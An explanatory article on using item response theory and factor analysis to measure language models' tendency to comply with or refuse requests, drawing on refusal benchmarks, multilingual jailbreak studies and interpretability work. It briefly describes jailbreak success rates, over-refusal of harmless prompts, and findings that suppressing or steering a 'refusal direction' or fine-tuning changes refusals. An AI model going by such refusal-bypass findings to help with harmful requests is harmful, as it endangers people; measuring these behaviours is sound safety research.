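# Item response and factor models of a language model's tendency to comply or refuse

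## From a refusal rate to a latent trait

Companies train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and to carry out the others. A refusal benchmark tests which requests a model refuses, using a list of prompts and a rule for classifying each reply as compliance or refusal. It usually yields one number per model, the compliance rate, or the share of prompts the model complied with. When the prompts are harmful, researchers also call this the attack success rate or the jailbreak success rate.

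Item response theory (IRT) is another way to analyze the same replies. Psychologists developed it for aptitude and school tests, where candidates may answer different questions but their scores must be on a common scale. An IRT model explains each answer by a hidden trait of the person answering and the properties of the question. Several research groups, most publishing in 2026, have treated language models as the candidates and prompts as the questions, so that the trait becomes a general tendency to comply or refuse. They use nearly the same mathematics but disagree about whether one such tendency is enough to explain the replies.

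### The response matrix

Every method here starts from a table with a row for each system, a column for each item, and that system's result on that item in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo's textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2026), calls this table the response matrix. The invented example below has four models and five harmful prompts, where 1 means that the model refused.

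| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The compliance rate records how many prompts each model answered (the row totals) but not which ones (the columns). All four models refuse P1, so it lowers every model's rate without distinguishing between them. Replacing P1 with a second prompt like P4 would raise the rates of B, C and D by 20 points each, although no model had changed. Models B and C both have a rate of 40%, but B refused the three prompts that models refuse most often, while C complied with P3 and refused P5, which even the strict model A answered. This pattern could be due to chance or a scoring error, or P5 may depend on something other than general strictness, but the rate cannot distinguish these explanations.

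Rates also stop being comparable when models have answered different prompts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, points out that IRT estimates, unlike raw pass rates, stay on one scale in that case.

### Where the ones and zeros come from

HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark that recurs throughout this literature, has 400 prompts in the version that Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard uses. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analyses 398 of them: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. SORRY-Bench is another collection of harmful prompts, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use 438 of them. OR-Bench tests for over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a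 question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also use 1,318 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of OR-Bench.

A judge then converts each reply into a 1 or a 0. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model with a grading guide. Most language-model judges give graded marks, so the researcher must also choose a cut-off. On HELM Safety, two judges mark each reply on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues count a pass only when both give full marks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, also accept only the highest safety category. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, use a more lenient rule. Their judge marks replies from 5 (a safe refusal) down to 1 (unsafe),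 and they count both 4 and 5 as safe. Invalid replies get a 0, which they treat as missing.

The judge's criterion matters as much as the cut-off. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* presents the replies of six older models to 938 prompts and labels each reply as harmful or not. When one prompt asked how to avoid a conviction for drunk driving, GPT-4 said it did not condone breaking the law, then listed practical steps, beginning with hiring an attorney. That reply is labelled "safe", but a judge asked whether the model had helped would probably have recorded compliance. Other prompts ask for things no text model could do, such as recognising someone's niece by her voice, and a model that says it is unable to do so gets the same label as one that refuses on principle. For IRT, an item is therefore the prompt together with its scoring rule.

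### The Rasch model and the 2PL

The simplest IRT model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each model one number and each prompt one number. Write θ for the model's position on the trait and b for the prompt's difficulty. The probability of the scored response, whichever reply the researcher has coded as 1, is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The probability is one half when θ equals b, and it approaches 1 as θ rises above b and 0 as θ falls below it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of Truong and Koyejo's book, notes that if one model's θ is d units higher than another's, its odds of giving the scored response are e^d times the other's on every prompt, because b cancels. As a result, when all models answer the same prompts, Rasch estimates rank them in the same order as the raw rate.

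The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination, a, to each prompt:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Suppose that refusal is the scored response and that a prompt has difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 1.5. For a model at θ = 0, a(θ − b) is −1.5 and the probability of refusal is 0.18. For a model at θ = 2, the probability is 0.82. A second prompt with the same difficulty but a discrimination of only 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62. Both prompts give a probability of 0.5 at θ = 1. The model at θ = 2 has odds of refusal about 20 times as high as the model at θ = 0 on the first prompt, but less than 3 times as high on the second, so a single reply to the first prompt is much stronger evidence of which model produced it.

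Some studies try a third item parameter, c, which sets a floor under the curve: P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). In a multiple-choice exam, c accounts for lucky guesses. Refusal tests have no obvious counterpart to guessing, although Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that a lenient judge could create a floor on HarmBench by passing some replies whatever the model does.

All these curves rise steadily as long as a is positive: more of the trait always makes the scored response likelier. (A different proposal, in which the chance of a good reply peaks within a middle band of the trait, gives up this assumption.)

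The probability P in these formulas is unobservable for a human candidate, who cannot meet the same question afresh a hundred times, but a language model can. Stanford AIMS Lab emphasizes that repeated sampling estimates P directly for a single cell. Zhang and colleagues collect ten replies per prompt for that reason. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collect one, with sampling randomness set to zero, so P in their study is better understood as a statement about what the fitted model can predict than as an observable frequency.

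### Fitting the numbers

Nobody knows θ, a or b in advance. In the invented matrix, P4 looks difficult because only A refused it, but A looks strict partly because it refused P4, so all the values are estimated together. For any set of values, the formula assigns a probability to the reply in each cell, and the product of these probabilities across the matrix is the likelihood. Fitting means finding values that make the likelihood large.

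Joint maximum likelihood holds each prompt's a and b fixed and finds the best θ for each model, then holds the θ values fixed and finds the best a and b for each prompt, and repeats. Each new model adds another θ to estimate, so adding models never makes the individual θ values more certain, and *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE* explains that the resulting item estimates are biased, especially discrimination. The usual remedy is marginal maximum likelihood, which Briggs describes in *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM*. It assumes a distribution of θ across the population of models and averages over it, so the first stage can estimate a and b without estimating each model's θ. A second stage then holds a and b fixed and places each model on the scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use this approach. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), which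 is about tests of ability rather than refusal, estimates the item values by a sampling method and also holds them fixed while placing new models.

The likelihood alone does not determine the scale's origin or unit. Adding 10 to every θ and every b changes no probability, since only the difference θ − b enters the formula. Doubling every θ and every b while halving every a also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The prompt with b = 1 and a = 1.5 becomes one with b = 2 and a = 0.75, the models at 0 and 2 move to 0 and 4, and the probabilities are still 0.18 and 0.82. Researchers therefore set the origin and unit by convention, most often by giving θ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (The Rasch model needs only the origin, because holding a at 1 already sets the unit.) A θ of 0 then means "typical of the models in this study", not neutral towards requests, and "twice as compliant"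 has no meaning on such a scale. Estimates from studies with different pools of models cannot be compared without further work, and Spagliardi and colleagues give the same warning about item parameters, which they regard as specific to the models tested.

The standard normal distribution for θ also acts as a prior, describing which values are plausible before any replies are seen. Suppose a model refuses all five prompts in a test where each prompt has b = 0 and a = 1. The likelihood keeps rising with θ, so the best-fitting value is infinite. With the standard normal prior, the estimate is 1.18, or 2.13 if the model refuses twenty such prompts. The prior pulls every estimate towards zero, but its effect weakens as replies accumulate. Estimates of a and b can also become extreme. If every strict model refuses a prompt and every lax one complies, the fit keeps improving as a tends to infinity.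 If nearly all models behave alike on a prompt, the estimate of b becomes extreme. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Spagliardi and colleagues limit both parameters with priors. Their prior for discrimination, a, is log-normal and permits only positive values, which affects the scoring of harmless prompts.

### What "difficulty" means here

When refusal is the scored response, a prompt is difficult if it is hard to refuse, meaning that even fairly strict models tend to comply. This differs from an exam, where a difficult question is one that is hard to answer. A blunt request for a nerve-gas recipe has low difficulty because nearly every model refuses it, even though the chemistry is demanding. Any model can write a slanted news article, but a request for one has high difficulty because even fairly strict models tend to comply.

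If a researcher scores compliance as 1 instead, θ and b change sign. The probability of complying is 1 − σ(a(θ − b)), which equals σ(a(θ′ − b′)) with θ′ = −θ and b′ = −b. Difficulty now means how hard it is to obtain compliance, so the nerve-gas request moves to the top of the difficulty scale. The discrimination a does not change. Most of the studies score refusal, or safety, as 1, so their θ is the compliance trait with its sign reversed, even where they call it "ability".

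A benchmark can mix the two senses of difficulty. One benchmark in Spagliardi and colleagues is a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that might help someone make a weapon, and it counts correct answers as unsafe. A model that knows little biology therefore gets a good safety score without refusing anything.

### What one trait claims

Stated exactly, the claim that one trait explains the responses is a claim about independence. For a model with trait position θ, the probability of a whole row of replies is the product of the separate probabilities:

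P(x₁, x₂, …, x_M | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ) × … × P(x_M | θ).

Psychometricians call this local independence. Replies to different prompts can still be correlated across a pool of models. Suppose half the models sit at θ = 0 and half at θ = 2, and two prompts like the sharper one above are each refused with probability 0.18 at θ = 0 and 0.82 at θ = 2. Across the pool, each prompt is refused half the time. If the replies were unrelated, both prompts would be refused in 25% of cases. The actual figure is 35%, because models at θ = 2 tend to refuse both and models at θ = 0 tend to refuse neither. Among models at the same θ, the correlation disappears, so knowing that a model refused the first prompt doesn't help predict its reply to the second.

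So a single trait is compatible with very uneven behaviour. A model may refuse 95% of requests about weapons and 30% of requests for song lyrics only because the prompts differ in difficulty. Stewart and colleagues note that when models respond differently to two sets of prompts, either the sets measure different things or they measure the same thing at different levels of difficulty, and that we cannot tell which from category labels. We can tell from the ordering of models. With a single trait and positive discriminations, a model that is more likely than another to refuse one prompt is more likely to refuse every prompt. If some models are reliably stricter about weapons but laxer about lyrics than others, no set of difficulties can reproduce that pattern with a single trait.

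Two prompts that share a fictional scenario or a template can produce matching replies for reasons θ does not cover, which violates local independence. Stanford AIMS Lab notes this problem for reading passages and prompt templates. A fitting program may well report the leftover correlation as an extra dimension, but that dimension is not necessarily a trait.

### Factors, loadings and several traits

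Factor analysis looks for the same hidden dimensions using correlations. A factor is a dimension that would explain the correlations among columns, and a column's loading measures how strongly it depends on the factor. With one factor, the correlation between two columns is the product of their loadings. Three columns with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. A column with a negative loading correlates negatively with columns that have positive loadings.

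When one factor cannot reproduce the correlations, the analyst adds another, and the factors may themselves correlate. If one prompt has a loading of 0.9 on the first factor, another has a loading of 0.8 on the second, and the factors correlate at 0.5, the two prompts will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Factor correlations matter a good deal in disputes over the number of traits. A single score loses little by merging two factors that correlate near 1, since they are interchangeable in practice, but it mixes unrelated traits when the correlation is near 0.

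The columns in the factor analysis can be benchmarks instead of prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first fit a 2PL to each of their eight benchmarks, which gives every model eight trait estimates, and then run the factor analysis on those estimates. A factor in their main results therefore reflects variation shared across whole benchmarks. By that stage, each model's responses to all the HarmBench prompts, for example, have been reduced to one estimate, so the method cannot find several traits within a single benchmark.

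Multidimensional IRT, by contrast, works on the cells of the matrix directly. Each model has several trait positions, θ₁ to θ_d, and each prompt has a discrimination on every dimension. Stewart and colleagues write the probability that model i passes prompt j as

P = σ( Σₖ aⱼₖ(θᵢₖ − bⱼₖ) ),

where k runs over the d dimensions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gather the difficulty terms into one constant per prompt, P = σ(aⱼ·θᵢ + dⱼ), which describes the same curves, because the replies bear only on the sum of the terms aⱼₖbⱼₖ. Strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on another. If a prompt has a discrimination of 1 on each of two traits and a constant of −1, a model at (2, 0) and a model at (0, 2) both give the scored response with probability 0.73.

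An exploratory fit allows every prompt to depend on every dimension. It can show that one dimension is too few, but rotating its axes doesn't change any prediction, so the dimensions have no natural interpretation. A confirmatory fit assigns prompts to dimensions beforehand, for example with one dimension each for HarmBench's direct, contextual and copyright prompts. This defines what each dimension is meant to represent, but how well the assignment predicts the replies still has to be tested.

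### Tests for the number of traits

Several of the tests use eigenvalues. A table of correlations among p columns has p eigenvalues, which add up to p, and the largest is the variance that the best single weighted combination of the columns can capture. For four prompts that all correlate at 0.6, the eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so one direction holds 70% of the variance. If the prompts instead form two pairs, correlated at 0.6 within a pair and 0.1 across pairs, the eigenvalues are 1.8, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so two directions hold most of the variance, with 45% and 35%.

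The **ratio of the first to the second eigenvalue** is 7 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Zhang and colleagues fit a single trait only if the ratio exceeds 3. That rule detects a dominant dimension, but there may be others. If the two pairs of prompts depend on two separate factors that correlate at 0.7, the eigenvalues are 2.44, 0.76, 0.4 and 0.4. The ratio is then 3.2, so the matrix passes the rule even though two factors generated it. With many prompts in each group, the ratio approaches 1.7 divided by 0.3, or about 5.7. Zhang and colleagues also report the Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin measure, which indicates whether correlations are suitable for factor analysis but does not count factors.

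**Parallel analysis** uses simulation to decide how many factors to keep. Even pure noise produces some eigenvalues above 1, especially with few models, so the analyst generates many random matrices of the same shape as the data and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds a set percentage, typically 95%, of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. Stewart and colleagues use a related method in which the random matrices also match each prompt's pass rate. If there were one factor plus noise, only the first eigenvalue should exceed its threshold.

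Scoring each reply as one or zero complicates both tests. A prompt that half the models refuse and a prompt that nine in ten refuse cannot correlate above 0.33, even if a single trait determines every reply. Ordinary correlations are therefore higher among prompts of similar difficulty, and groups of easy and hard prompts can look like separate factors. Stewart and colleagues use their eigenvalue check as a screen and rely mainly on fitted IRT models, which explicitly account for difficulty.

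Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add two measures of how well a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit, and values below 0.06 conventionally count as close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the factor model with a baseline in which nothing correlates, and values above 0.95 conventionally count as acceptable.

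**Held-out log-loss** measures how well the fitted model predicts replies it has not seen. The researcher hides part of the matrix, fits the model to the rest, and averages −ln p over the hidden replies, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.82 for a refusal scores 0.20 if the refusal comes and 1.70 if it does not. Guessing one half everywhere scores 0.69. On HarmBench, where Stewart and colleagues find a pass rate of 0.67, always forecasting 0.67 would score about 0.63, so an IRT model must score lower than that to be useful. Stewart and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

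What a held-out test measures depends on which data the researcher hides. Stewart and colleagues hide a random 20% of the cells, so the fitting data still include other replies from the same model and other replies to the same prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues hide whole models and compute the likelihood of their complete rows, which tests whether the structure carries over to models outside the fit.

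The **Akaike and Bayesian information criteria**, AIC and BIC, need no hidden data. They reward fit and charge for complexity:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L and BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where L is the likelihood, k the number of fitted quantities and n the number of observations. Lower is better again. Complexity mounts quickly in this field. Stewart and colleagues' one-trait 2PL has 877 quantities (two for each of 398 prompts and one for each of 81 models), and their exploratory model with ten traits has 8,770. What n should be is less obvious than the formula suggests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues take the number of models, 134 in their multidimensional fits, which makes each extra quantity cost 4.9. The gap between AIC and BIC in Stewart and colleagues' results implies that n is the number of replies used for fitting, roughly 25,800, and a cost of 10.2. BIC is about twice as severe on additional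 traits in one study as in the other.

### The direction of scoring

With harmful prompts alone, it hardly matters whether 1 stands for refusing or complying, because switching the coding reverses every column. The choice matters once harmless prompts are included. A researcher may score every reply by what the model did, with 1 for compliance throughout, or by the benchmark's criteria, with 1 for refusing a harmful prompt and 1 for answering a harmless one. These methods produce different matrices because they code replies to harmful prompts in opposite ways. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the second method, so that a larger estimate always means better performance on the benchmark in question.

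The four invented models also receive two harmless prompts. The strict model A refuses both, B and C each refuse one, and D answers both.

| Model | Complied, of 7 | Rewarded responses, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 3 |

The models' compliance counts range from 1 to 6. Their reward scores are much closer, with three models tied and the fourth one point behind, because A's strictness gains points on the harmful prompts and loses points on the harmless ones. Both columns correctly summarize the same 28 replies, but compliance measures a tendency, while reward measures how well a model meets a standard of conduct. A model can score well on reward only if it distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

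Labels can mislead even on harmful prompts. In Stanford AIMS Lab's matrix for Do-Not-Answer, 1 means a harmful reply, but the page describes the scores as if they were exam results. It labels refusals "incorrect" and ranks ChatGLM2 first, with harmful replies to 9.1% of prompts, and Llama-2-7b-chat last, with 0.3%.

The choice of scoring direction matters little in factor analysis, because reversing a column changes the sign of its correlations and its loading but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. It matters more in a 2PL that requires positive discriminations. Suppose that a single tendency to comply governs all seven prompts, and that a researcher scores by reward and fits one trait to the pooled matrix. Because the harmful prompts outnumber the harmless ones, θ will represent strictness, and the chance of a rewarded reply to a harmless prompt will fall as θ rises. A positive discrimination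 cannot produce a falling curve, so the estimated discriminations of the harmless prompts will be pushed towards zero, making those prompts look uninformative. A second trait will then seem necessary to describe replies that one trait produced.

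## The view that one trait governs compliance with harmful requests

On this view, a model that readily helps with fraud will also readily help with theft, weapons and harassment, because all these replies depend on one compliance trait. Types of harm would differ only in how hard they are to refuse. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' May 2026 study of refusals in ten languages. They found one dominant factor across models and inferred that models refuse different types of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. The evidence for the factor is much stronger than the evidence for the mechanism.

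### The models and the prompts

Zhang and colleagues used the MultiJail benchmark, which has 315 English prompts and a translation of each into nine other languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Swahili and Javanese, for a total of 3,150 prompts. They gave every prompt ten times to each of 61 model configurations and collected about 1.9 million replies. A configuration is a base model with particular sampling settings, which control how often the model picks less likely words. The configurations use only 16 base models, most of them small, fast models from 2024 and 2025. Google made six of them, xAI four, OpenAI three, Anthropic two and DeepSeek one. The team ran 14 of the 16 at four settings each.

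Refusal was by far the most common outcome. Across the 18 categories of harmful prompts in MultiJail, the share of safe replies ranged from 87% for child abuse to 98% for requests for personal information.

### The formula

The team extended the 2PL to several languages. For model j, prompt i and language l, the probability of a safe reply is

P = σ( aᵢ [ (θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ) ] ).

The first two terms describe the model, and the other three describe the prompt. English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero for English and the formula reduces to the ordinary 2PL, with β as the difficulty.

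| Term | Meaning | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's base robustness (the compliance trait reversed) | 61 |
| δ | Shift in that model's robustness in another language | 549 |
| β | Hardness of the prompt in English | 315 |
| γ | Extra difficulty of every prompt in another language | 9 |
| τ | Extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, beyond γ | 2,835 |
| a | Discrimination of the prompt | 315 |

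Suppose a prompt has a = 1 and β = −0.7, and a model has θ = 1.3. In English, the probability of a safe reply is σ(2.0), or 0.88. If the model's shift in Swahili is −0.3 and Swahili adds 0.2 to every prompt's difficulty, the probability falls to σ(1.5), or 0.82. If this prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(0), or 0.50.

The largest τ in the data is 8.6, for a request in Swahili for help hot-wiring a car. The same request has a τ of 8.2 in Bengali, but according to a native speaker, the Bengali version is about how to warm up a car. A large τ can therefore reflect a translation error instead of a gap in safety training. τ is also the same for every model, so it cannot be evidence for a second trait.

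The shift δ, by contrast, varies between models. It gives each model ten positions, one per language, and θ is strictly its position in English. Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.70 for θ and 0.38 for δ. If the shifts were independent of θ and of one another, models' positions in English would correlate at 0.88 with their positions in another language, and their positions in two other languages would correlate at 0.77. When the team refitted the formula with each of the other nine languages as the reference, the rankings by θ correlated at 0.88 on average.

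Some of the differences between languages are large. The eight configurations of xAI's Grok that do not reason before answering complied with 35% of the English prompts but only 19% of the Bengali ones. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, contrary to the usual expectation that safety training fails mainly in languages with little training data. The study's one-trait claim therefore applies across types of harm, but describing a model's compliance across languages takes more than one number.

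### The anchor prompts

As with θ and b in the 2PL, the replies alone cannot determine all of these terms, because raising γ for Swahili by 0.3 and lowering every Swahili τ by 0.3 leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts and held their τ close to zero in every language, so any shift the anchors share must come from γ or δ. They also gave τ a prior that pulls most values towards zero but lets a few remain large. The anchors cannot separate γ from δ, because the replies would be the same whether every prompt were harder in a given language or every model were weaker in it. Separating them requires a prior or a further constraint.

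A good anchor is a prompt that shows no differential item functioning between languages, meaning that a model of given robustness should be as likely to refuse it in Thai as in Italian once the general difference between the two languages is taken out. Few prompts come close to meeting this standard. After the team excluded prompts that nearly every model refused or nearly every model answered, one standard selection method yielded no anchors, so they devised their own ranking and compared the result with two methods that do not rely on IRT. On the more dependable of these, the anchors had a median bias statistic of 20, against 52 for the other candidates, but the typical anchor still behaved differently than it did in English in three of the nine languages.

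The team also tested the method on simulated replies, where they knew which prompts had gaps. When a quarter of the prompts had gaps resembling those in the real data, 9% of the chosen anchors were faulty. This rose to 27% when half the prompts had such gaps. In the worst case, where half the prompts had gaps and all of them ran in the same direction, the method did worse than choosing anchors at random. Faulty anchors would distort comparisons between languages, but they matter less for the claim about types of harm, which rests on a separate factor analysis.

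### The factor results

The columns in that analysis are MultiJail's 18 harm categories rather than its individual prompts. The categories have high positive correlations with each other, so a configuration that is strict about one type of harm tends to be strict about the others. The first eigenvalue is 7.37 times the second. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the ratio is 3.31, barely above the team's threshold of 3.

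These ratios differ in how strongly they count against a second trait. Suppose that 18 categories fell into two groups of nine, that each group depended on its own trait, and that categories within a group correlated at 0.6. A ratio of 7.37 would then require the two traits to correlate at about 0.82, so merging them into one score would lose fairly little information. A ratio of 3.31 would require a correlation of only about 0.58, and models that matched on one trait could then differ a good deal on the other. The MultiJail result therefore supports a single dominant trait, while the XSafety result is compatible with two clearly distinct traits. The mix of prompts may explain this difference. XSafety includes goal hijacking, in which a prompt tries to divert the model from its original task, and how a model responds may depend on something other than its willingness to help with harm.

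Averaging replies by category also makes one factor easier to find, because it obscures any traits that distinguish prompts within a category. Many MultiJail prompts have more than one label, such as "violence" and "weapons". If such a prompt counts towards both category averages, as it does in the team's tally of the largest τ values, the two averages will correlate partly because they include the same replies.

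High refusal rates could also produce an artificial single factor. If nearly every model refuses nearly everything, the categories will look alike whatever lies behind them. Zhang and colleagues examine this in an appendix with Yen's Q3, a check on local independence that correlates the differences between observed replies and the fitted model's predictions for pairs of prompts. The correlations averaged 0.027 for prompts in the same category and 0.004 for prompts in different categories. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.2 suggest dependence.

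This is good evidence against a strong separate trait for each category, but weaker evidence against other kinds of structure. Positive and negative values cancel in an average, so a mean near zero can hide groups of prompts with much higher correlations. A trait that cuts across the categories, such as weakness to a particular style of request, would not show up as a difference between within-category and between-category pairs. The small difference that the team found is also too consistent to be chance. Finally, Q3 has the least power on prompts that almost every model refuses, which is the situation that led to the check, because the residuals there hardly vary.

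The same appendix measures how closely the configurations agree on which categories are hardest to refuse. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, is 0.46. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are not simply refusing everything at a uniform rate. That seems right, but the figure is also some evidence against the one-trait view. A single trait should put the categories in much the same order for every model, unless the categories' prompts differ greatly in discrimination or spread of difficulty. For animal abuse and for bullying, the middle half of the configurations' ranks spreads over ten places out of 18. Some of this could be noise, since two categories that are both refused about 93% of the time can easily swap places.

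### Sixty-one configurations of sixteen models

Changing a model's sampling settings barely changes its θ. Two configurations of the same base model differ in θ by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.47 for configurations of different base models that have similar compliance rates. Differences between base models account for 99.7% of the variance in θ. For comparing models, then, the 61 rows contain little more information than 16 rows would.

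Zhang and colleagues therefore refitted their formula with one configuration per base model. No model moved by more than one place in the ranking, theft still had the highest τ, and the share of configurations that were least safe in English rose from 36.1% to 37.5%. The extra configurations evidently did not distort these results. But the results are not evidence about the number of traits, because θ would be just as stable if it were an average of several traits.

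The effective sample size is even smaller than 16, since models from one developer share training data and methods. *CogBattery* (2026), which gave language models tasks from human psychology, addressed this by running its factor analysis on 54 individual models and again on the averages of their 23 families. It found two dimensions both times. Zhang and colleagues' models come from five families, too few for that check.

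With so few independent models, a small group of outliers can create a dominant factor. The non-reasoning Grok configurations may be such a group, since their compliance rate in English is 35%, compared with 10% for the Grok configurations that reason first. Suppose that eight of 61 rows were four standard deviations laxer than the rest in every category, and that the categories were uncorrelated among the other 53, so that strictness about fraud did not predict strictness about weapons. Every pair of categories would still correlate at about 0.65 across all 61 rows, and a single factor would dominate. Repeating the analysis without the Grok models would show how much of the first factor depends on them.

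A judge biased for or against one model's style could have a similar effect, by moving all of that model's category scores together. This seems a minor problem here. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their main judge, GPT-5.2, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet for three configurations, the measured compliance rates rose by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points and the order of the three stayed the same.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has defined the population these models are sampled from. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) raises this problem for all factor analysis of language models, and adds that the method assumes the same pattern of loadings for every model. If refusal had a different factor structure in Google's models than in xAI's, a pooled analysis would describe neither group accurately.

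### Strictness without harmless prompts

MultiJail was meant to contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get the highest θ. Zhang and colleagues call θ "robustness", but their data cannot distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that refuses many requests, harmful or not. The factor they found is a tendency to refuse requests that mostly sound harmful. Their design cannot show whether this factor also governs responses to harmless requests, or whether a benchmark that included them would reveal a second dimension.

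Some of the prompts are not clearly harmful. The team asked GPT-5.2 to rate how harmful each of the 315 English prompts looks on its face, and it placed 45 towards the benign end. One prompt asks how to prevent criminals from using the writer's credit card details online. A model gets the same credit for refusing this prompt as for refusing to help with an attack.

Failure to understand a prompt can also look like strictness. In Javanese, about 4% of the replies from Grok models showed that the model had not understood the language. Excluding these replies and the requests that the provider's filter had blocked raised the Javanese compliance rate only from 15.4% to 16.1%, so misunderstanding can explain little of the difference between languages.

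### From a factor to a mechanism

A factor describes how models differ, whereas a mechanism is inside each model. If every model had a single mechanism for refusing, and models differed mainly in its strength, there would be one dominant factor, but other arrangements would produce the same correlations.

A strong single factor can appear even when each category of harm has its own refusal mechanism. If every model had 18 unconnected mechanisms, one for each MultiJail category, breaking the weapons mechanism would have no effect on how a model handled fraud. The strengths of the mechanisms would still tend to correlate across models, because a developer that invests heavily in safety will probably train its models on all the categories. If each mechanism's strength correlated at 0.9 with the developer's overall effort, and nothing else connected them, every pair would correlate at 0.81. The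 first eigenvalue would be 14.8 and the other 17 would be 0.19 each, a far cleaner single factor than the one in Zhang and colleagues' data.

A single refusal mechanism within each model also doesn't guarantee a single factor across models. All of a model's refusals might pass through one final mechanism that receives signals from separate detectors for weapons, fraud and so on. If some developers had trained the weapons detector well and others the fraud detector, several factors would appear across models.

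Psychologists have had this argument about intelligence for a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a general factor called g summarises the pattern. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* compares three possible explanations: there may be one underlying ability, each test may draw on an overlapping selection of many small processes, or separate abilities may strengthen one another as a child develops. All three predict positive correlations between tests. The article concludes that g explains differences between people well but provides no information about the architecture of the mind. *Considering the Appropriateness of the Factor Analytic Operationalization of Allostatic Load* makes a similar argument about allostatic load, the cumulative wear that stress causes in the body. It warns that a general factor in people's biological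 measurements reveals little about the process behind it.

Experiments that change a single model can help, because they hold the developer constant. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened one of 24 dispositions at a time, such as cooperation or narcissism, and measured what happened to the others. The side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the intended effect. In all three models tested, for example, fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. They also found that models changed in characteristic ways whichever disposition they targeted. Training can therefore move several dispositions together unintentionally, which is another way for separate mechanisms to become correlated across models. Hunter and colleagues treat compliance with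 harmful requests as one disposition, so they did not test whether making a model laxer about fraud also makes it laxer about weapons. Their design could test this by replacing the 24 dispositions with categories of harm.

### Evidence from inside models

Zhang and colleagues also cite interpretability research, which studies a network's internal activity. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. A direction is a particular combination of those numbers, and it can be more or less active at a given moment.

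In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that a single direction in each model's activations controlled whether it refused. This is the closest thing to direct support for a shared mechanism. But they pooled harmful requests from several collections and compared them with harmless ones to find what the harmful requests had in common. They did not test whether different types of harm also have their own mechanisms.

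Later, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) identified several directions that influence refusal independently of one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 types of refusal in three open models and found that each type had its own direction. Some types involved harm, such as hate speech or help with crime, and others involved requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In the one model for which the paper describes the comparison in detail, the typical similarity between two directions was between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

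Those differences had little effect on whether a model refused. Making any of the 11 directions more active increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features that many types of refusal share, together with a long tail of features specific to a style or subject. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), a study of one of the same models, also found that the language of a refusal could change while the model kept refusing.

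A shared core fits the one-trait view fairly well, particularly for harmful requests. The directions for safety refusals were more alike than the full set of 11. The clearest sign of a separate mechanism came from outside the safety categories, where models still refused many incomplete or unanswerable requests after the safety direction was suppressed. However, Joad and colleagues studied only models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters, and they make no claim about much larger ones.

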